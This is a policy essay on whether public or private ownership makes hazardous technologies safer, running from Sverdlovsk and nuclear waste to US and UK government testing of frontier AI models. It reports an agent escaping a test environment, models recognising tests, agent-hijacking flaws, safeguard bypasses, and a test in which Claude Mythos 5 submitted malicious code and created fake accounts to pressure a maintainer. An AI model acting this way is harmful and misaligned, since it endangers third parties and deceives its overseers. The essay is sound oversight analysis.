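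Public bodies can also have political allies who shield them from regulation. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, fought environmental laws that stood in the way of its Tellico Dam. It lost in court, but Congress then passed a law exempting the dam. The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal had warned in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

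Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports Konisky's view that governments could give public bodies stronger incentives and more help to comply, instead of privatising them. Konisky said privatisation can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. Part of the gap in compliance may exist because public bodies take on the hardest jobs, such as serving places where no company could make a profit.

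### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

A secret military laboratory, unlike a water utility, may have no outside regulator. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), and killed at least 66 people. Maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001).

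The military didn't tell local health officials what had happened. Doctors might have saved more lives if they had known, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Case records in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) support this. The spores escaped on 2 April, and doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April. At least 41 of the 66 victims died after 11 April, and many of them had no symptoms in the first week after the release. Early antibiotics would probably have saved some of them.

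The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, its security service, confiscated the hospital records. Outsiders took more than a decade to establish the truth. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had consulted, said as late as 1988 that the meat story was "completely plausible".

Meselson's team could visit only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The researchers used gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with families to work out where the victims had been in the first week of April. They could place 66 patients, including some survivors, and 60 of them had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that started at the compound. Animals had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April and seldom did so the rest of the month.

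The secrecy also let the work continue. The Soviet Union had signed a 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so it couldn't explain the leak without admitting it had broken the treaty. Boris Yeltsin, who ran the region in 1979 and later became Russia's president, said the head of the KGB had ordered production in Sverdlovsk to stop, but that the laboratories moved elsewhere. A new site in Kazakhstan later produced a strain three times as lethal.

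### The Manhattan Project and its waste

Democratic governments have also hidden dangers from the public. The Manhattan Project's scientists took some extreme risks seriously, and correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion couldn't ignite the atmosphere. But officials didn't warn people living near the first test, in New Mexico in 1945, and radioactive fallout landed on their land. In 1954, a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll exploded with two and a half times the force government scientists expected, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Hardly anyone outside the weapons programme could have checked the calculations about the atmosphere or the bomb's force beforehand.

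The factories that made the bombs did more lasting damage. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1995), the US government paid little attention to the environmental effects of making nuclear weapons from the 1940s until the late 1980s. The cleanup could cost as much as $1 trillion. The government spent more than $23 billion on it between 1989 and 1993 without fully cleaning up a single major facility. In 2026 GAO still considered the cleanup a high-risk area of government. Davies and Probst's *Regulating Government* calls these sites the country's worst hazardous waste problems.

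For decades the government largely supervised itself. High Country News' *Workers need protection* reports that the Department of Energy, which owned the sites, was the only federal agency exempt from regulation by the national workplace safety agency, and that it had long put production ahead of its workers' safety. Private contractors ran most of the sites, so this record doesn't reflect only the conduct of public employees. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for bombs, seeking evidence of environmental crimes. Plutonium work there stopped within six months.

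Military rivalry and secrecy explain much of this record. A public laboratory can operate without either, as Apertus shows, but a classified national project to build AI before a rival does would have both, as the weapons sites and Sverdlovsk did.

### An agency with two jobs

The US Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories after the war. From 1954 it was also responsible for encouraging companies to build nuclear power plants and for deciding whether those plants were safe. In the mid-1960s, researchers working for the commission estimated that the worst possible reactor accident could kill about 45,000 people. The commission withheld the study until 1973. A regulator that wasn't also promoting nuclear power would have had less reason to withhold it.

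Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission into two agencies in 1974. One took over the development of nuclear power, and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took over safety (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*).

James Erwin, a campaigner for lower taxes, argues in The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* that the old commission is a warning against nationalising AI. He recommends a "light-touch regulatory framework" instead. The commission's history supports his warning better than his recommendation, because Congress responded by creating a regulator whose only job was safety. All the reactors in Hausman's study operated under that regulator.

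Splitting the agency wasn't enough to prevent accidents. In 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a privately owned plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake without serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged his employer to warn other plants, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. After the accident, the industry set up an institute to inspect plants and share lessons among them.

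### The 737 MAX and safer flying

Private companies can hide dangers as well, especially when a regulator relies on them too much. Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model, and wanted airlines to be able to fly it without expensive pilot retraining. The plane's larger engines could push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software that automatically pushed the nose down. Boeing left this software, which relied on a single sensor, out of the pilots' manual. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the plane, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

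In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the plane.

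Boeing later agreed to pay a criminal fine of $244 million. The grounding, which lasted 20 months in the United States, cost it around $20 billion, roughly 80 times as much. Like the reactor owners in Hausman's study, Boeing had far more to lose from a shutdown than from a fine. But it evidently didn't expect a shutdown, or didn't think a crash was likely enough to worry about.

The 737 MAX crashes were an exception to a large improvement in airline safety. Arnold Barnett of MIT has estimated that from 1968 to 1977, passengers on commercial flights worldwide had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying each time they boarded a plane. From 2018 to 2022, the chance was about 1 in 13.7 million, even counting the two 737 MAX crashes. Better engines, navigation and training account for some of this improvement, so accident investigation doesn't explain all of it.

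Independent investigation probably helped, though. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't write rules or fine anyone. It has been separate from the rest of the government since 1975. It publishes its findings even when they embarrass the FAA, so airlines and manufacturers elsewhere can correct a fault before it causes another fatal crash.

Near misses are useful for the same reason. In December 1974 a TWA plane hit a mountain near Washington because of a misunderstanding about how low it could safely fly, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its pilots, but TWA's pilots hadn't heard about the incident. In 1976 the US government started a confidential system for reporting such incidents, run by NASA. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to it can usually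 avoid a penalty.

Reports help only if someone acts on them. The FAA both runs US air traffic control and oversees its safety. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close to each other near Washington's Reagan airport more than 15,000 times between late 2021 and the end of 2024. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing 67 people.

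### Conditions that matter more than the owner

The two worst accidents at nuclear power plants happened under different kinds of ownership. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in 1986. A private company, TEPCO, owned Fukushima, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011. Both accidents followed warnings. A reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's had partly melted near Leningrad in 1975, but Soviet officials withheld the lessons from operators elsewhere. In 2008 TEPCO estimated that a tsunami more than 15 metres high, well above the plant's defences, could hit Fukushima. It didn't tell the regulator, which was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, until days before the disaster.

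Three protections were missing or weak in many of these cases: an overseer with no stake in the project, a way for others to learn about failures, and a penalty large enough to change the owner's decisions. Commercial aviation usually has all three, and airlines can be very safe whether or not a state owns them. Emirates, owned by the government of Dubai, has never lost a passenger in a crash. Aeroflot, the Soviet state airline, had frequent crashes, which Soviet newspapers rarely reported.

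Public ownership makes penalties harder to impose, as Konisky and Teodoro found, and military secrecy can remove all three protections. Laws could restore some of them at a public AI laboratory, for example by letting an outside body suspend its models and allowing its directors to be fired for hiding an incident. That might work for a laboratory like the one behind Apertus, but it would be much harder for a project that a president considered essential to beating China, because Congress could exempt the project as it exempted the Tellico Dam.

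### Learning before the first disaster

Aviation became safer partly because people learned from hundreds of crashes. Those crashes were terrible, but society survived them. People may not be able to learn this way with AI, because an accident could be a catastrophe with no second chance. Suppose a technology has 20 hidden flaws, each with a 5% chance of causing an accident in any year, and engineers fix each flaw after its first accident. There would be about one accident in the first year, but only about one every three years after two decades, because engineers would have fixed about 13 of the flaws. If one in ten accidents were catastrophic, the chance of at least one catastrophe during those 20 years would be 73%.

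AI developers therefore need to learn more from near misses than airlines do. Some near misses have already happened, such as when an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment at OpenAI in September 2026. Attempts at misuse may also fail several times before one succeeds, which would give developers some warning. But a more capable model could be dangerous in ways that earlier models weren't, and one that could detect tests might behave well until its release. In either case, a long run of harmless incidents would be weaker evidence of safety than the same record at a nuclear plant.

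Publishing near misses is also harder in AI, because a detailed account of how a model got around its safeguards could help someone repeat it. Developers could share the full account with competitors' safety teams and regulators, and give the public a shorter one. Even this requires officials willing to share what they know, and if governments kept the results of their model tests secret, other developers couldn't learn from them.

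Fines after a catastrophe would come too late, so penalties have to follow warning signs. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose about $550 million if a regulator suspended all its models for ten days, compared with a fine of at most $1 million for violating California's SB 53. The threat of suspension could give AI companies the same reason to be careful that Hausman sees in reactor owners. It would also give them a strong reason to hide near misses. A partial solution, based on aviation's confidential reporting system, is to be lenient with those who report a mistake promptly and save the harshest penalties for those who conceal one.

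Hiding a near miss would be easier in AI than in most other industries. Meselson could reconstruct the Sverdlovsk leak from graves and weather records 13 years later, but if a model nearly escaped from a classified data centre, the only evidence might be logs that the project controlled. An outside inspector would need access to those logs while the project was running, whether a company or a government owned it.

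## Has government involvement helped or slowed AI safety work?

The US and British governments have tested companies' frontier models since 2024, which gives more direct evidence of how governments behave around AI than their handling of reactors and germ laboratories. Their testers have found serious flaws that companies then fixed, which probably made those models safer. But in 2026 the US government stopped publishing its test results, penalised a company for limiting military use of its model, and delayed releases by two companies. There is much less evidence that government involvement slowed safety research itself.

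### Tests that companies agreed to

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit of the Commerce Department, access to their major new models before and after release. Government testers try to make a model do something dangerous, such as helping with a cyberattack, and tell the company what worked. The company can use the results to strengthen its safeguards before the public gets the model, but it doesn't have to.

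OpenAI described some benefits of government testing in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). American testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports about its safeguards against biological misuse. This is good evidence that the testing helped. OpenAI had an interest in making the partnership look successful, but companies rarely invent flaws in their own products.

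In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security. That autumn CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which found that agents based on the most secure one were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. DeepSeek's models also repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government claims as the American models did. The US government had an obvious stake in these results, but CAISI published its methods, so outsiders could judge whether the comparison was fair.

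More of the leading labs agreed to testing in May 2026. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, saw such agreements as proof that the government could protect people without coercing companies. Later that month, however, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing CAISI's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

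### Two limits on military use

The US military, meanwhile, wanted Anthropic to lift more restrictions on its AI models than the company was willing to lift. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

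The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons. The company argued that lawmakers had not written existing laws with AI surveillance in mind, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control. At a meeting on 24 February, War Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He warned that if Anthropic did not drop its limits by 27 February, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without them. The judge pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential.

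After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier it considers likely to spy on or sabotage its systems.

The government argued that an army can't depend on software whose maker might disagree with a mission. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, pointed out that Anthropic could change the safeguards and weights of later versions. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but the military needs to know whether it can use a critical system for any lawful purpose. This is a reasonable argument for buying a different model, but a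 much weaker one for also ordering civilian agencies to drop Claude.

Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the California court set aside one designation. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that officials had conceded Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody fully understands. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation under a broader supply-chain law. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design", Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

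Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

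The immediate effect on safety may be small. Anthropic's two limits were only promises in a contract, and the company could not see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use. The Pentagon had also moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

The effect on other companies could be larger, since they now know what may happen if they refuse. Constantin also reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on. This protects soldiers from software that suddenly stops working, but it could also make a company that finds a dangerous flaw wait for permission to fix it.

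The case for public ownership depends on public officials being more careful than private executives. In this dispute, the officials were less careful, at least by Anthropic's standard. But a ministry of war has unusually strong reasons to want fewer limits, so the dispute is weak evidence about how a health ministry or public university would behave.

### A 30-day review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding security holes in software. At first the company gave access only to a limited group of organisations, so that they could look for vulnerabilities. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to make it more routine for defenders to get this kind of head start.

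Under the order, officials use a classified test to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". A company that takes part then gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Those partners can look for security flaws in their own systems before everyone else gets the model.

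Suppose a new model can find 1,000 security holes in the software that banks and hospitals use, and their engineers can fix 30 a day. If everyone gets the model at once, criminals can try to exploit all 1,000. If the banks and hospitals get it 20 days early, only 400 are left when everyone else gets it. This is a good reason for a short delay, as long as the trusted partners include the organisations that need the head start.

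The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that nobody has published criteria for choosing those partners. It also objects that the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that independent, federally funded research centres check the assessments. Many of these centres already have secure facilities and staff with clearance, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

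The order states that it creates no mandatory licence. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and that the order cites no such authority. But the Commerce Department can restrict exports, and it used that power ten days later.

### The restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for the general public. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on both models that barred foreigners from using them, and Anthropic suspended access. Developers in India lost the models overnight, according to Constantin. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic".

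The government said it restricted Mythos for security reasons, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the controls may have been legitimate. The process is harder to defend. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the restrictions, but its findings had little effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access. In November, Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public.

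On 26 June, two weeks after the Anthropic case, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch and changed the plan at the government's request. OpenAI also said it didn't want such government vetting to become "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE, 2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

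A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was finished but wouldn't describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The government still hadn't published it in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders therefore didn't know which models it covered, who had access to the framework, or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. Such sharing matters a lot to Britain, whose testers depend on American companies.

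Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls this "de facto licensing". He argues that after the controls on Anthropic, no company could treat a government request as voluntary. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, described the approvals as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. Both men come from the political opposition, but OpenAI's account of its release supports their description.

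Their description doesn't establish that officials have abused the system. Conner describes two hypothetical abuses, in which the government gives the Republican Party early access to a model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats, or secretly demands changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. Either would be a serious form of political bias, and secrecy would make both easier to hide.

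### Who CAISI answers to

CAISI has some of the government's best technical staff, but no law protects its role or requires anyone to follow its advice. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

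In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, the pause was meant to last while agencies carried out the June order. Officials worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could continue testing internally.

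Some secrecy is reasonable, but CAISI could leave out the details that would help an attacker and still publish the model's overall results, its test methods and whether the company has fixed the problem. It hadn't resumed publishing by November.

By October the administration had renamed CAISI again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. That month he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the task force and answer to two presidential advisers. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

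In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the centre's officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Critics fear that political staff could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. This is plausible, since the centre's experts had little say in the June decisions.

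Nobody has documented a case in which the White House changed one of the centre's findings, but outsiders would have trouble noticing such a change because the centre has stopped publishing. Clayton's job also includes keeping the United States ahead in AI. If the same officials promote American AI and supervise the people who test it, they will face the conflict of interest that led the Atomic Energy Commission to withhold its accident study.

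The administration still relies heavily on companies to supervise themselves. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. According to ABC News, officials haven't said how they will check whether companies comply. The White House says Trump has asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

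Congress could give the centre more protection. A bill that the House science committee considered in June would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million and have the centre license independent auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors, but they wouldn't have to follow its advice.

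### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI began in November 2023. Like its American counterpart, it depends on companies' cooperation and can't block a release, but it has published much more. It released Inspect, a free set of testing tools, in 2024, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of tests on more than 30 models in December 2025.

According to that report, the best models could complete about half of a set of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. UK AISI also found ways around the safeguards of every model it tested. Experts took about 10 minutes to find a general method for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. This suggests that some companies' safeguards had improved greatly, but that a determined expert could still get past them.

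| | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times the US centre's |
| Vulnerabilities credited to it in company documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | None | Several |
| Publication of test results | Stopped in June 2026 | Continuing |
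| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Work on bias | Political slant in Chinese models | Not a focus since February 2025 |

ABC News puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times that of the US centre, CAISI, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Transformer's ratio is lower because it includes half of a two-year $10 million loan in the American figure, and both ratios imply a British budget of $80–90 million. Even by Transformer's ratio, Britain spends almost 30 times as much per resident on its institute as the United States does, although American companies build most of the models.

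The vulnerability count may understate CAISI's work, because a company decides what to include in its documents, and CAISI may have reported flaws privately. Still, the count is consistent with the difference in funding and staff. UK AISI also has closer links to the rest of its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the national cybersecurity agency.

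Government tests can also create danger. In July 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI says no harm resulted.

It published its findings in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may be due to models recognising the test. In its own account, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

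The incident revealed something that a closed test might have missed, but it put an unsuspecting volunteer at risk. UK AISI handled the aftermath far better than the Soviet army handled the leak at Sverdlovsk, since it told the public within months. However, it investigated itself, and an independent body like the one that investigates American air crashes would be better placed to ask why the test had access to the open internet.

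### When companies keep researchers out

AI companies can slow outside safety research without government involvement. Their terms of use commonly forbid people from trying to get around a model's safeguards, because criminals do this. But researchers have to try the same thing to test whether the safeguards work.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers avoid testing AI systems for flaws because they fear losing their accounts or being sued. The image-generation company Midjourney, for example, suspended the artist Reid Southen's accounts while he was documenting how its software reproduced scenes from films. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but a company that chooses who gets in can favour people unlikely to embarrass it.

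The paper asks companies to promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and report what they find responsibly. It also asks them to promise not to close those people's accounts, either by having an independent body such as a university vouch for researchers or by offering a fair appeals process. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. These promises would let many more people look for flaws in released models, though they wouldn't give outsiders the access to unreleased models that government testers have.

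American law already offers researchers some protection. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that researchers who planned to create fake profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination wouldn't commit a crime merely by breaking the sites' terms of use. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But neither the ruling nor the policy stops a company from closing a researcher's account or suing. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety and bias research from a law against bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought companies' own terms were the main obstacle. Congress could remove that obstacle and speed up safety research by giving good-faith testers legal protection.

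Companies also choose what their scientists may publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for some generative AI papers to protect its competitive position. It also reported that DeepMind had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT, although a person close to DeepMind said the company didn't block papers on security flaws. Unlike CAISI, companies have no general duty to inform the public, but researchers lack the information they need whether a company or a government withholds it.

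### Delay to releases, delay to research and lost knowledge

The delay to releases is well documented but short. The government's approved partners got GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and the administration cleared it for everyone by 8 July, 12 days later. Anthropic's own decision to hold back Mythos delayed public access by about two months. The June restrictions on Anthropic were more disruptive because they took a product away from people already using it.

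Even a 30-day review of every model wouldn't necessarily slow progress. If a company releases a model every six months and keeps working on the next one during each review, every model reaches the public 30 days late, but the delay is still only 30 days after five years. The delay could grow if reviews became longer, or if lost sales left the company with less money for research. RANE warns that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors, but nobody has measured such an effect.

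There is even less evidence that safety research was delayed. Outside researchers couldn't test Fable 5 while it was unavailable, and some foreign researchers may have changed their plans. Turmoil at CAISI may also have distracted its staff or driven some away, though two people familiar with its work told Transformer that testing continued as before. Researchers could measure any delay by comparing how long outsiders take to publish the first safety tests of each new model after restricted and unrestricted releases.

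The loss of public knowledge is the best-documented harm. CAISI stopped publishing evaluations, the Commerce Department removed its description of testing agreements, and the White House kept its framework secret. How much this matters for safety depends on what the missing reports would have contained. If CAISI finds a way around one company's safeguards and tells only that company, competitors with the same weakness may not learn of it. UK AISI's publications and the companies' own documents fill some of the gap, but Americans must then rely on a foreign government and on the companies whose models they want to check.

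Almost all of this government work concerns catastrophic risk and security. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. Trump's order centres on cyberattacks. A model could pass all these security tests and still score women's CVs unfairly. Testing for such bias wouldn't require a classified facility or 30 days, and publishing the results wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.
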